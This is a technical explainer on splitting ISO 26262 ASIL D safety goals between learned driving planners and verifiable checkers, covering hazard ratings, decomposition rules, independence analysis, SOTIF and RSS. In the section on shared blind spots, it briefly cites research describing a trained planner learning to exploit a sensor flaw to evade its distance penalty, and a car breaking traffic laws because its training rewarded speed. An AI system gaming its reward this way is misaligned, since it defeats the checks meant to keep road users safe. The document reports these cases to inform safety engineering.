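# Splitting the ISO 26262 ASIL D goal "do not cause an accident" for learned driving planners

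## How ISO 26262 rates a hazard and lets a requirement be split

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. ISO published the first edition in 2011 and the second in December 2018, replacing the first. Carmakers and their suppliers use the standard to decide how rigorously they must specify, build and verify a piece of hardware or software, with more rigour required where a malfunction could do more harm. The required rigour is graded in four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A (lowest) to D (highest).

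A good deal of the software in a self-driving car falls at the top of this scale, ASIL D. One such component, the planner, sets the car's path and speed over the next few seconds, and a wrong output can kill someone. Many developers now train the planner on driving data instead of writing its rules by hand, and nobody knows how to verify such software to ASIL D. A popular approach is to let the learned planner drive and have a simpler component, which engineers can verify, prevent accidents. The ISO 26262 procedure for dividing work this way is called ASIL decomposition. Its rules are short but easy to misread, and understanding them requires knowing how engineers arrive at a "D" rating.

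### What counts as a malfunction

Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. Schildbach (2018) explains the terms of this definition in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means injury to people, so vehicle damage alone does not count. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers cannot remove all risk and need only remove the part that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances. A malfunction is a failure or any behaviour that departs from the design intent.

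ISO 26262 does not cover hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a planner may work exactly as its designers intended and still hit a cyclist because the design was not good enough for the situation. Such hazards fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO excludes "nominal performance" from the scope of every part of ISO 26262, including *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), which contains the rules for splitting. It is hard to tell a malfunction from an inadequate design in a trained network, because nobody has written down the network's intended behaviour in full.

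The analysis starts from an "item", which is a function of the whole vehicle together with the system that performs it. Schildbach explains that this system must include at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. A planner has no sensor or actuator, so it is not an item but an element inside one, such as "automated driving on country roads". Engineers write safety goals for what the car does, whichever component is at fault. Even defining the item is difficult for an automated vehicle, because roads, weather, animals and other drivers combine in so many ways that, in Schildbach's view, the number of requirements grows enormously and may even become infinite.

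### Severity, exposure, controllability

The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. Engineers list the ways the item could malfunction, using brainstorming, structured failure analysis or records of past faults. They then pair each malfunction with driving situations where it could hurt someone. For example, unwanted full braking is a nuisance in an empty car park but dangerous on a motorway with a truck close behind. Each pairing is a hazardous event, and engineers give it three scores.

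| Scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | light to moderate injuries | severe injuries, survival probable | life-threatening to fatal injuries | – |
| Exposure (E) | very low probability of being in the situation | low | medium | high |
| Controllability (C) | simple to control | most drivers could prevent the harm | difficult or impossible to control | – |

Each scale also has a zero (no injuries, an extremely rare situation, or an event that anyone can control), and an event rated zero on any scale gets no ASIL.

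Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation being assessed, regardless of how reliable the component is. A planner that errs every day gets the same rating as one that errs once in ten years, because the rating sets how rigorous the work on the planner must be. Controllability assumes an average driver who is fit to drive and has ordinary training.

The official table that turns three scores into a rating amounts to an addition, as Schildbach shows. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything less gives QM, "quality management", which means ordinary good engineering practice with no special safety measures. For the worst severity, S3, the table looks like this:

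| Exposure, with S3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | B | C | D |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E1 | QM | QM | A |

For S2, every cell drops by one level, and for S1 by two. Of the 36 combinations, half give QM and one gives D.

Choosing the scores takes judgement because the class descriptions leave room for discretion, even though the German Association of the Automotive Industry publishes tables of exposure values for common situations and the engineering society SAE has a guide to all three scales. Two competent teams could differ by one step on exposure, which would change the rating by a whole ASIL.

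### A planner that steers into oncoming traffic

Suppose a car drives itself on ordinary two-lane roads, with nobody ready to take the wheel, and the malfunction is a planned path, or trajectory, that crosses the centre line in front of an oncoming car. A head-on collision at country-road speed can easily kill, so severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time on roads with oncoming traffic, so exposure is E4. No driver can intervene, so controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which gives a rating of ASIL D.

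Engineers derive a safety goal from this event, a top-level requirement such as "the car shall not steer into oncoming traffic", and the goal is rated ASIL D. A full HARA would also produce goals against braking too late, braking without cause and accelerating when the road ahead is blocked, each with its own rating. "Do not cause an accident" is shorthand for all of these goals, but ISO 26262's rules for splitting apply to one requirement at a time.

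The score depends on the driving conditions. If the developer confines the car to motorways with a solid barrier between the carriageways, oncoming traffic becomes rare. At E1, the same malfunction scores 7, which is ASIL A. The car could still swerve into another car in the next lane, and that event needs its own scores.

An attentive driver can lower the controllability rating, C. If most drivers with their hands on the wheel could pull the car back in time, the event is C2, the sum is 9 and the goal falls to ASIL C. If practically any driver could, the event is C1 and the goal falls to ASIL B. But having a driver doesn't always lower the rating. If two cars are forty metres apart and heading towards each other at 80 km/h each, they will meet in less than a second, and almost no one can swerve sharply enough in that time. The event stays at C3 and the goal at ASIL D, even though the system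 only assists. Developers of driver assistance can respond by making the malfunction easier to control, for instance by capping the steering force so that the driver can overpower it. Schildbach counts better controllability among the legitimate purposes of a safety goal.

That option disappears once the human may stop paying attention. From automation level 3 upwards, the system drives within set conditions, and the person in the seat may be unable to exert any control. Schildbach therefore expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general, which makes high ASILs the normal case.

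### How the D travels down to the software

A safety goal describes the car as a whole and can't be programmed directly, so engineers refine it in stages. They first write functional safety requirements, which call for measures such as a supervisor that detects faults, a driver warning or a redundant component. From these they derive technical safety requirements, which they assign to particular hardware and software. At each stage the new requirement inherits the highest ASIL among its parents. If one piece of steering software serves both an ASIL B goal and the ASIL D goal about oncoming traffic, the team must develop it to ASIL D. Without a split, the planner inherits ASIL D from the goal in the same way.

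In daily work, engineers use an ASIL to choose their methods. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2011), the first edition of the part on splitting, explains that tables list engineering methods and mark each one, for each ASIL, as highly recommended, recommended or neither. For example, semi-formal modelling languages are highly recommended for describing a design at ASIL C and D, while an informal description can be enough at B. A team that wants to use a method outside the table must justify it.

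A program can also inherit an ASIL from other software on the same control unit. Schildbach says the team must develop all programs on a unit to the highest ASIL among them, unless it can show "freedom from interference". This takes hardware that stops one program from overwriting another's memory, and a watchdog that keeps each program to its time slot. Messages between control units also need protection against corruption. So a learned planner that shares a computer with an ASIL D component inherits ASIL D if the partition between them is weak, even if the split assigned the planner a lower ASIL.

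### The permitted splits

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists three reasons to split a requirement: a complex element may be unable to meet a high ASIL, meeting it may cost too much, or the team may want to use an element developed outside ISO 26262. All three can apply to a learned planner at once, since its makers often rely on open-source tools and libraries that never went through the standard's process.

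ASIL decomposition replaces one safety requirement with two redundant requirements, which are assigned to independent elements and may carry lower ASILs. The rules are in Clause 5 of Part 9. The details here follow the 2011 text; BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), the British issue of the second edition, keeps the clause under the same title.

| Original requirement | Permitted pairs |
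|---|---|
| ASIL D | D(D) + QM(D), C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D) |
| ASIL C | C(C) + QM(C), or B(C) + A(C) |
| ASIL B | B(B) + QM(B), or A(B) + A(B) |

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the safety goal, and it stays the same however many times the team splits the requirement. For an element marked "B(D)", read as "B of D", the team uses ASIL B methods to help meet an ASIL D goal. Some duties still follow the level in brackets. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary of the current edition, gives the example of confirmation measures, which are the reviews, audits and assessments by which a company checks its own safety work. For a B(D) element, the company applies these measures at the level required for ASIL D.

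One way to remember the permitted pairs is to count QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, so that each pair adds up to the original rating. A team may choose higher ratings than the scheme requires, but not lower ones. For example, B(D) + A(D) and C(D) + QM(D) are not valid splits of D because each adds up to only 3.

A team may also split a requirement more than once. ISO's example splits a D requirement into C(D) and A(D), then splits the C(D) into B(D) and A(D), giving three elements. In principle, a team could continue until four A(D) elements cover an ASIL D goal. Each would have to be able to meet the goal alone, and the team would have to show that all four are independent of one another, so splitting saves less work than it appears to.

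The most important pair for a learned planner is D(D) + QM(D). The planner takes the QM(D) requirement, and a checker, which judges the planner's output and can reject or replace it, takes the D(D). When one element performs a function and another guards it, ISO recommends giving the guard the higher rating, because guards are usually smaller and simpler. The planner must still have its own safety requirement, even if ordinary quality management is enough to develop it.

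### Two conditions

Everything above depends on two conditions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a proposal for assessing cars at automation level 3 and above, also identifies them as the prerequisites for a split.

The first is that each of the two new requirements must satisfy the original requirement by itself. ISO notes that this provides redundancy by definition. The planner and the checker therefore cannot divide the work between them. If the planner avoids oncoming cars on bends and the checker avoids them on straight roads, neither can meet the goal alone, and both partial requirements stay at ASIL D. For the same reason, a checker that works only below 60 km/h cannot take over the D rating for a car that drives at 100 km/h. The planner's lower rating means that engineers need less confidence in it, but it must still perform the whole task.

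Second, the two elements must be sufficiently independent. Without independence, both inherit the initial ASIL. The planner then goes from QM(D) back to ASIL D, and the split only adds a second component that the team must also develop to ASIL D.

Decomposition generally does not apply to the element that selects or switches between channels. If logic chooses whether the planner or a fallback steers the car, that logic keeps the full ASIL D rating, because having two good channels does not help when it chooses wrongly. If a team cannot make a function safe by switching it off, the team must also show that the redundant elements will be available when the car needs them.

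Schildbach points out that the designers of ISO 26262 mostly had "fail-silent" functions in mind, such as stability control, which can shut down on a fault and leave the driver in charge. A moving car with no driver must keep steering and braking after a failure. A checker that can only reject plans is therefore not enough, because something must still bring the car to a safe stop.

The clause can be used at any level, from the functional safety concept down to individual software units. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) argues for splitting requirements as early as possible, preferably in the functional safety concept. When a team splits a requirement at the software level, ISO 26262 requires it to check independence across the whole system, where the two programs may share a processor or a power supply.

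### Looking for shared causes

Engineers establish independence through a dependent failure analysis, which looks for single causes that could make both elements fail. The vocabulary in the current edition of ISO 26262 defines two kinds of dependent failure. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail, as when the planner floods a shared data link and blocks the checker's messages. In a common-cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes both elements fail, as when excessive supply voltage damages both computers.

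A common-cause failure is worst when both elements fail in the same way, which ISO calls a common-mode failure. In one of ISO's examples, a circuit compares two temperature sensors and switches the system to a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays below 5 °C and the circuit does not detect the fault. Comparing the outputs of lockstep processors at every cycle likewise misses an error that is identical in both.

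In the country road example, suppose the checker compares the planned trajectory with the same list of nearby vehicles that the planner uses. If the perception software has missed the oncoming car, the planner steers across the centre line and the checker approves the trajectory, though neither has malfunctioned. An analyst would look for shared inputs like this list, and then for shared hardware, power, clocks and communication. Less visible links come from development, such as a mistaken assumption in a specification that both teams used.

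Running two copies of one program is the simplest form of redundancy, but it generally does not justify a lower ASIL because both copies contain the same design errors. ISO 26262 allows an exception if analysis shows that the copies are sufficiently independent or that the shared causes of failure lead to a safe state. Schildbach cites experiments in which independent teams wrote versions of the same software and were likely to make the same errors, which limits the benefit of writing the software twice. The standard sets no numerical threshold for sufficient independence, so it has to be shown through argument and evidence. The second edition added guidance on the analysis, including an annex with a framework for finding dependent failures.

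### ASILs are not probabilities

Multiplying failure probabilities is a common but mistaken way to justify splitting an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements. The reasoning is that ASIL B stands for some small probability of failure, so two independent ASIL B elements fail together with the square of that probability, which is small enough for ASIL D. The mistake probably survives because its conclusion matches the table of permitted splits.

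Random hardware failures, such as a worn-out transistor or a flipped bit, occur at rates that engineers can estimate. Systematic failures come from errors in a specification, design or program, and recur whenever the triggering conditions do. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. *SISSA* (2024), a study of fault and attack monitoring in vehicle networks, notes that under ISO 26262 such failures are hard to quantify with probabilistic methods. The standard's main defence against them is a disciplined development process, and the ASIL sets how strict that process must be.

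Numerical targets do exist for random hardware failures, which are counted in "fit", or failures per billion hours of operation. Schildbach gives the permissible rates as 10 fit for ASIL D, or one failure in a hundred million hours, and 100 fit for both C and B. Since B and C share a target, they can hardly stand for different probabilities. Multiplying two hourly failure rates also gives the wrong unit, a rate per hour squared, and a real calculation would need to include how long a first fault can go unnoticed.

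ISO also states that a split does not change the requirements on random hardware failures, so the computers, sensors and wiring behind a D(D) + QM(D) pair must together still meet the 10 fit target of the original goal. Schildbach describes how teams divide up this limit. If a control unit's manual specifies 3 fit, 7 fit remain for everything else. Redundant hardware can make the target easier to meet, but an engineer has to show that from failure rates and fault detection, because the ASIL labels are not part of the calculation.

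A second, easily confused set of figures applies to "proven in use" arguments, which sometimes let a team skip the development process for a component with a long record in the field. The team must then show that the incident rate observed in real operation is below 1 fit (one incident per billion hours) for ASIL D, 10 for C, 100 for B and 1,000 for A. A million cars driven for an hour a day would take almost three years to accumulate a billion hours.

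Allowing B(D) + B(D) to substitute for D seems best read as an engineering convention that two separate pieces of careful work, each sufficient alone, give about as much confidence as one piece of very careful work. That is plausible for brakes and steering, where the industry has long experience, but the industry has much less experience with learned software.

*Risk Management Core* (2023) observes that ISO 26262 handles risk only implicitly, through the three scores, and uses one letter to express both how much risk a measure must remove and how dependable the measure must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* adds that the standard never states how much risk it accepts. One can reconstruct the order of magnitude, which is near a benchmark based on the lowest natural death rate of any age group. But the accepted risk per hazard is the same however many hazards there are,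 so a system with fifty hazards may carry far more total risk than one with five. The paper proposes explicitly mapping ASILs to failure probabilities in a revised or new standard. Schildbach considers the present failure rates too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles, but adds that finished systems usually do far better than the targets.

### Which edition applies

The second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018, is in force, and ISO has marked its Part 9 "to be revised". Work on a third edition is well under way. According to *Road vehicles*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, the revision of Part 3, which contains the HARA, began on 21 October 2024. The notice gives Part 3 a new title, "Product development at the item level".

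Anyone who splits an ASIL D requirement does so under the 2018 rules until the new edition of ISO 26262 appears. The revised rules for splitting, in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*, were still at the working-draft stage in spring 2026, and comments on the second working draft closed on 3 March. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened twelve-week ballots on the drafts of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, on hardware, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes. National standards bodies can vote on them until early January 2027. In January 2024 the testing company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would not appear before 2027, which still looks right because the ballots remain open in December 2026.

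## Why a learned planner cannot carry the goal alone, and what a split must achieve

Without a split, the planner inherits ASIL D from the safety goal, and its developers must follow Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, at the strictest level. Part 6 arranges the work in a "V". Down the left side, engineers write the software's safety requirements, design an architecture to meet them, and specify each small unit in enough detail for a programmer to write it. They check each new document against the one before. Up the right side, they test the units, then the units joined together, then the finished program against its safety requirements. An assessor should be able to trace any piece of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

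### Where a trained network falls short

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 methods for this work in the 2011 edition of Part 6, including several that concern test coverage. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) explain in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that, depending on the ASIL, a team must show that its tests ran every statement, took every branch, or made each condition in a decision change the outcome by itself. These measures mean little for a neural network, because a typical network does the same arithmetic for every input. A single test can therefore run every line of its code and reveal almost nothing about how the car will behave in other traffic.

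*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) finds that about 40% of the standard's 34 methods for single software units do not apply to a trained model at all. This loss is less serious than it sounds, because many of those methods are coding practices that a network has no use for, such as never using one variable name for two things.

Salay and Czarnecki's later assessment is more worrying. They asked how many of the verification and testing methods remain usable if a component has no specification, or if nobody can read its inner workings. They gave each recommended method a weight of 1 and each highly recommended method a weight of 2. The score is the weight of the usable methods divided by the total weight, averaged over the four ASILs.

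| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Full specification, but an unreadable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A large driving network usually has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki did not score them together, but a method is useful only if it works despite both, so the scores for such a network can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

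Salay and Czarnecki reject the claim, sometimes made by developers, that the training data is the specification. A specification covers every possible input, while a training set is a finite list of examples that may not be representative and in which dangerous situations tend to be rare. Training also doesn't count as verification, since it only fits the model to those same examples. Under Part 6, a team must treat each failure on a known test case as serious, because programmers can remove any software error they know about. But trained models normally get some test cases wrong, and retraining to fix one error can introduce others.

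Most of these arguments come from perception, where the usual example is that nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. Planning is slightly easier to specify. Given the positions and speeds of nearby cars, an engineer can write a rule against crossing the centre line in front of one of them. But nobody can fully write down good driving, which includes knowing when to nudge into a queue, how long to wait behind a cyclist, and whether to trust another driver's indicator. Salay and Czarnecki propose a "decision gate" at the start of a project, at which the team asks whether it can specify a safety requirement completely. If it can, the team must program that requirement instead of using machine learning for it. Where a component has several requirements, they suggest splitting off the ones that can be programmed. This is much of the engineering case for separating a learned planner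 from a programmed protective part.

End-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands or a path, make the separation harder. Salay and colleagues point out that such a network has no stable units for Part 6 to apply to, because retraining on slightly different data can rearrange its internal structure. In 2017 they recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end networks, but several developers have since built their systems around them.

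### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The main addition since those assessments is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI components and ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, to cover their inadequate performance. It contains a life cycle for AI components, a method for deriving their safety requirements, and guidance on data, testing and monitoring in the field. One annex analyses the gaps between ISO 26262 and machine learning, and another deals with identifying software units inside a neural network, the problem Salay and colleagues raised.

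It does not tell developers how a learned planner can reach ASIL D. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, a structured case with evidence for why its component is safe enough. ISO does accept that ISO 26262 is sufficient as it stands for some AI technology. That probably helps with small models, since Mohseni and colleagues note that shallow and linear models with few inputs avoid the worst verification problems. Proving properties of a deep network, however, is NP-hard, so no known method is sure to stay practical as the network grows.

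CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), an article from Volkswagen's software company, likewise notes that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how an AI system should achieve an ASIL. To fill this gap, two CARIAD engineers propose adding three phases to the life cycle (preparing data, training the model and deploying it) and defining properties that the result of each phase should have, such as robustness. A component is assigned a higher ASIL when the test methods are more effective at establishing those properties. Development teams at Volkswagen already use the concept, and one says it exposed gaps in its training data. Still, it is one company's proposal, and an outside assessor does not have to accept it. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026, so an official method may still appear.

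### A planner can work correctly and still decide badly

Suppose the planner on the country road pulls out to overtake a tractor. The sensors, software and computer all work without a fault, but the training data contained few fast motorcycles, and the planner misjudges the speed of an oncoming one and collides with it. Engineers would call this planner functionally safe because nothing malfunctioned. Its failure was one of nominal safety, which concerns how well the system drives when nothing has failed.

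ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) calls the weakness behind such a crash a "functional insufficiency". The weakness can be in the specification, such as an overlooked unusual road sign, or in performance, such as a sensor with too short a range. It does harm only when something in the situation, called a "triggering condition", activates it. Here, the triggering condition was the fast motorcycle.

ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, which would bring them under ISO 26262. It keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers only departures from it. ISO 21448 explicitly covers the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. The boundary between the two standards is not always clear in practice. Salay and colleagues describe a car that breaks traffic laws to arrive sooner because its training rewarded speed. They attribute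 this to a fault in the reward and therefore place it under ISO 26262, but the reward could equally be called an insufficient specification.

Most of a learned planner's bad decisions probably fall under ISO 21448 (SOTIF) rather than ISO 26262, which contains the rules for splitting. ISO 21448 assigns no ASILs. Instead, a team sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, and collects evidence that the car meets it. Developing a checker to ASIL D gives confidence that it does what its specification requires, but the team needs separate SOTIF evidence that the specification catches enough of the planner's mistakes.

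### Is "do not cause an accident" a safety goal?

Strictly speaking, "do not cause an accident" is not an ISO 26262 safety goal. It names neither a malfunction nor a driving situation, so nobody can score its severity, exposure or controllability. The word "cause" also raises the question of who is to blame when two cars collide, which Mobileye's RSS model is meant to settle with formulas.

A team could write "do not cause an accident" at the top of its requirements as shorthand for all its hazard-specific goals. Everything below it would then inherit ASIL D, including functions whose own hazards warrant only ASIL A or B. The shorthand would also obscure that the list of goals may be incomplete, since a car can satisfy every goal on it and still crash in a way nobody listed.

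"Drive the car" and "avoid accidents", the usual names for the two halves of the split, are plain-language labels and not terms from ISO 26262. They describe roles and not requirements, so to find out whether a split is valid, a team has to go back to the individual goals and ask of each one whether both halves could meet it alone. For a checker that only looks for collisions, the answers differ:

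| Safety goal | Can a collision checker meet it alone? |
|---|---|
| Do not steer into oncoming traffic | Yes, if it can see the oncoming car and has a safe manoeuvre to substitute |
| Brake in time for an obstacle | Yes, if it can apply the brakes itself |
| Do not brake hard without cause | Only if it also judges whether braking is needed |
| Do not stop in a live traffic lane | No, because a stationary car is not on course to hit anything |
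| Do not enter a junction on red | No, unless it also checks traffic lights |

The planner must also have each of these goals among its own requirements. This can be tested by imagining that the checker is gone and the planner does exactly what its requirements specify. If they specify only that it follow the route smoothly and keep up with traffic, it could meet them all and still drive head-on into a lorry. "Drive the car" is therefore no substitute for the original goal, and the planner needs a requirement such as "drive the car without steering into oncoming traffic".

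People who talk of splitting "do not cause an accident" usually mean one of three arrangements. The standard requires that each part can satisfy the original requirement alone and that the parts are sufficiently independent, and the arrangements differ in how well they meet these two conditions.

### A QM planner with an ASIL D checker

Here the planner is QM(D) and the checker is D(D). One of the patterns Salay and Czarnecki describe for containing a learned component is a monitor, developed to a high ASIL, that switches the component off when it detects an error and brings the system to a safe state. A moving car has to perform a manoeuvre to reach that state.

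The planner satisfies the first condition if its own requirement is the whole goal and it can meet that requirement. The checker's task is harder because it must keep the car out of oncoming traffic whatever trajectory it receives, even a random one. It therefore needs data on where the other cars are and where they are heading.

The ASIL D burden therefore moves to the checker and everything it relies on. If the checker gets its list of cars from a trained object detector, the detector must meet ASIL D too, and the team has the same problem with the detector that it had with the planner. Salay and Czarnecki suggest making the requirement stricter until engineers can specify it. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be met with lidar or radar and conventional signal processing, and the obstacles include the pedestrians.

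The drawback is that a detector unable to tell a child from a drifting plastic bag will make the car brake for both. Ten metres is only an illustration. A car at 80 km/h covers that distance in less than half a second, and a checker for oncoming traffic must detect vehicles much further away and measure their speed. Even so, this arrangement fits the standard best, because it needs no new theory of how to verify a network if someone can build the checker's sensing without a network.

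### Two ASIL B parts

A team could instead develop the planner and a separate collision-avoidance function to B(D) each. The collision-avoidance function then becomes easier to build.

The difficulty is that the planner must now achieve a real ASIL. Salay and Czarnecki's figures suggest that a network that fails at ASIL D is unlikely to pass at ASIL B. Their scores hardly vary between ASILs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03. A team working at ASIL B has fewer strongly recommended methods to apply, but it loses about the same share of them because it lacks a specification or a readable model. The arrangement would be valid if developers had an accepted way to bring a learned planner to ASIL B. ISO/PAS 8800 does not provide one, so for now a team would have to convince its assessor with something like CARIAD's concept or an argument of its own.

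### A division of tasks

"One part drives, the other prevents accidents" most naturally means that the planner handles progress and comfort while the protective part handles safety. This is not ASIL decomposition, because the planner has no safety requirement and so provides no redundancy. The protective part must meet the whole goal at ASIL D on its own.

Such a design can still be acceptable. Salay and Czarnecki describe one called a "safety envelope", in which a programmed component provides all the safety-critical functions and a learned component optimises the car's behaviour within the limits the programmed one allows. They classify this as independent parallel redundancy, which seems generous, since only one of the two components is responsible for safety. A team that builds it should assign the goal to the programmed component and show that the learned planner cannot interfere with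 that component. The hardware may look the same as in a D(D) + QM(D) split, but the difference matters when the programmed component misses something, because the planner in this design has no safety requirement to meet.

A worse split divides the hazards, making the checker responsible for collisions and the planner for traffic lights. If running a red light is an ASIL D hazard, the learned planner must again meet ASIL D.

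Engineers made mistakes of this kind before learned planners existed. In *ASIL Decomposition*, D'Ambrosio and Debouk (2013) examined how industry programmes applied the rules and discussed "modified" ASIL algebra, in which engineers combine ratings in their own ways. They suggest this may happen because carmakers need to partition a system to give each supplier its requirements, and because designers like to assemble systems from components that already have ratings. Both reasons also apply to learned planners, since a carmaker might well buy the planner from one company and the collision avoidance from another.

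### Hazards that pass a collision check

Needless hard braking is the most awkward case, because a checker can cause it as well as miss it. If the planner brakes sharply on a motorway with nothing ahead, a simple collision check accepts the trajectory because it doesn't lead towards an obstacle, but the truck behind may not stop in time. The checker's own mistakes also tend to cause needless braking. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), some kinds of unwanted deceleration rate ASIL D in their own right. Making a checker more cautious to protect one ASIL D goal can therefore violate another.

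Stopping in a live lane poses a similar problem. It can be deadly on a motorway at night, yet a collision checker rates standing still as the safest plan and often uses it as its own fallback. To judge where stopping is acceptable, the checker would need information about lanes, hard shoulders and visibility.

Many traffic rules exist to prevent collisions with vehicles that the car cannot yet detect. If the car runs a red light, the checker may detect no conflict until a van appears from behind a building, when it may be too late to brake. The same is true of overtaking before a blind bend. An engineer can add such rules to the checker one by one, but each rule gives it more to perceive and makes it more complex, and the reason for trusting the checker was that it was simple.

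### Does a QM planner still need a safety analysis?

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm think that many engineers take a QM rating to mean "not relevant to safety". Their counter-example is a driver-assistance feature for hands-free driving on motorways, which uses AI-based perception to decide whether the car is on a suitable road. In their scenario, the car is on an ordinary road near a motorway, the software wrongly places it on the motorway, and the driver accepts the offer to go hands-free. The car then computes a wrong trajectory, leaves its lane and hits something.

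They rate this event S2, E2 and C2 in their hazard analysis. The sum is 6, which means QM, and they record no safe state because the driver is responsible for activating the feature in the right place. In the SOTIF analysis, the same event has a severity and a controllability above zero, which is enough under ISO 21448 to require an assessment of the remaining risk. A hazard rated QM under ISO 26262 can therefore still need a risk assessment under ISO 21448.

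The example shows that a gap is possible but not how large it is. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high and report no tests. They then derive sample requirements, including one that the software should misjudge the type of road no more than once in ten hours. Elsewhere they give an illustrative risk target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, ten hours is 1,000 kilometres, so the permitted error rate is a thousand times the target. Most such errors would do no harm, because the driver would decline the offer or correct the steering, but a real project team would have to show that these safeguards keep all but one in a thousand errors from causing an undesired event.

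The hands-free feature was rated QM because its hazard scored low, whereas a QM(D) planner faces an ASIL D hazard and gets its low rating only because a checker backs it up. If a component rated S2 and C2 needs a SOTIF analysis, a planner rated S3 and C3 certainly does.

There is still a case for a QM planner, but a narrower one. Part 6 methods would not have made a network much safer, so little is lost by dropping them, and engineers can work on the checker instead, where their effort does more good. But QM determines only how much ISO 26262 work the planner needs. How often the planner makes dangerous decisions still matters, because no checker catches everything, so more bad plans mean more accidents. Each time the checker intervenes, it may also brake hard in traffic, which is itself a hazard. A developer who chooses a QM planner should therefore be able to say how often it errs and in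 which situations.

### Shared blind spots

Performance limits also affect the second condition, independence. Two components with separate computers, power supplies and programmers could pass a conventional dependent failure analysis and still both fail to see a grey car in fog.

*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) proposes extending the analysis to such shortcomings. It covers the whole chain from cameras, radar and lidar through perception to the decision algorithms, and adds SOTIF-related limits of the technology to the shared causes analysts should look for.

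ISO 21448 distinguishes single-point insufficiencies, which lead to hazardous behaviour by themselves, from multiple-point insufficiencies, which do so only together with a weakness in another element. Adding a checker is meant to turn the planner's single-point weaknesses into multiple-point ones. This fails wherever one triggering condition activates weaknesses in both the planner and the checker. On the country road, an analyst would check how each condition, such as low sun, spray from a lorry or a vehicle of unusual shape, affects what the planner and the checker can each detect. Low sun may blind both if they depend on cameras, but it probably will not blind a checker that uses radar.

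Even a small overlap between the planner's errors and the checker's can greatly increase the rate at which dangerous plans get through. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake in one situation out of 10,000, and the checker misses one dangerous plan in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in ten million situations. Now suppose that 1% of the planner's mistakes happen in fog that makes the checker miss them too. The combined rate rises to about one in 900,000, which is eleven times worse, and nearly all of these failures happen in the fog. Error rates can be multiplied, unlike ASILs, because they are measured frequencies, but the product gives the combined rate only if the errors are independent.

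Training can create shared weaknesses too. Two networks trained on the same recordings may have the same gaps, so Salay and Czarnecki want diversity in the training data as well as in the type of model. Salay and colleagues describe how a planner trained by trial and error, with a penalty for driving too close to other cars, might learn to exploit a flaw in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance. A checker that used the same sensors would also fail to detect the distance in the situations the planner had learned to seek out.

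Unlike a list of shared power supplies, an extended analysis of this kind can never be complete, because nobody can name every triggering condition in advance. The list of conditions has to grow with experience on the road. The analysis also requires replaying the scenes in which the planner went wrong and counting how many of them the checker missed, a test that neither component's own team would run by default.

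## Mobileye's RSS: a formal definition of not causing an accident

A checker can enforce "avoid accidents" only if engineers turn the phrase into a test that a computer can run on every planned trajectory. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduces RSS.

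Under RSS, a car should never cause a crash, and it should be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. This is a weaker goal than never being in a crash, which only a car that never leaves the car park could guarantee. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. "Reasonable" comes from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm someone. RSS is an attempt to write that duty down as formulas.

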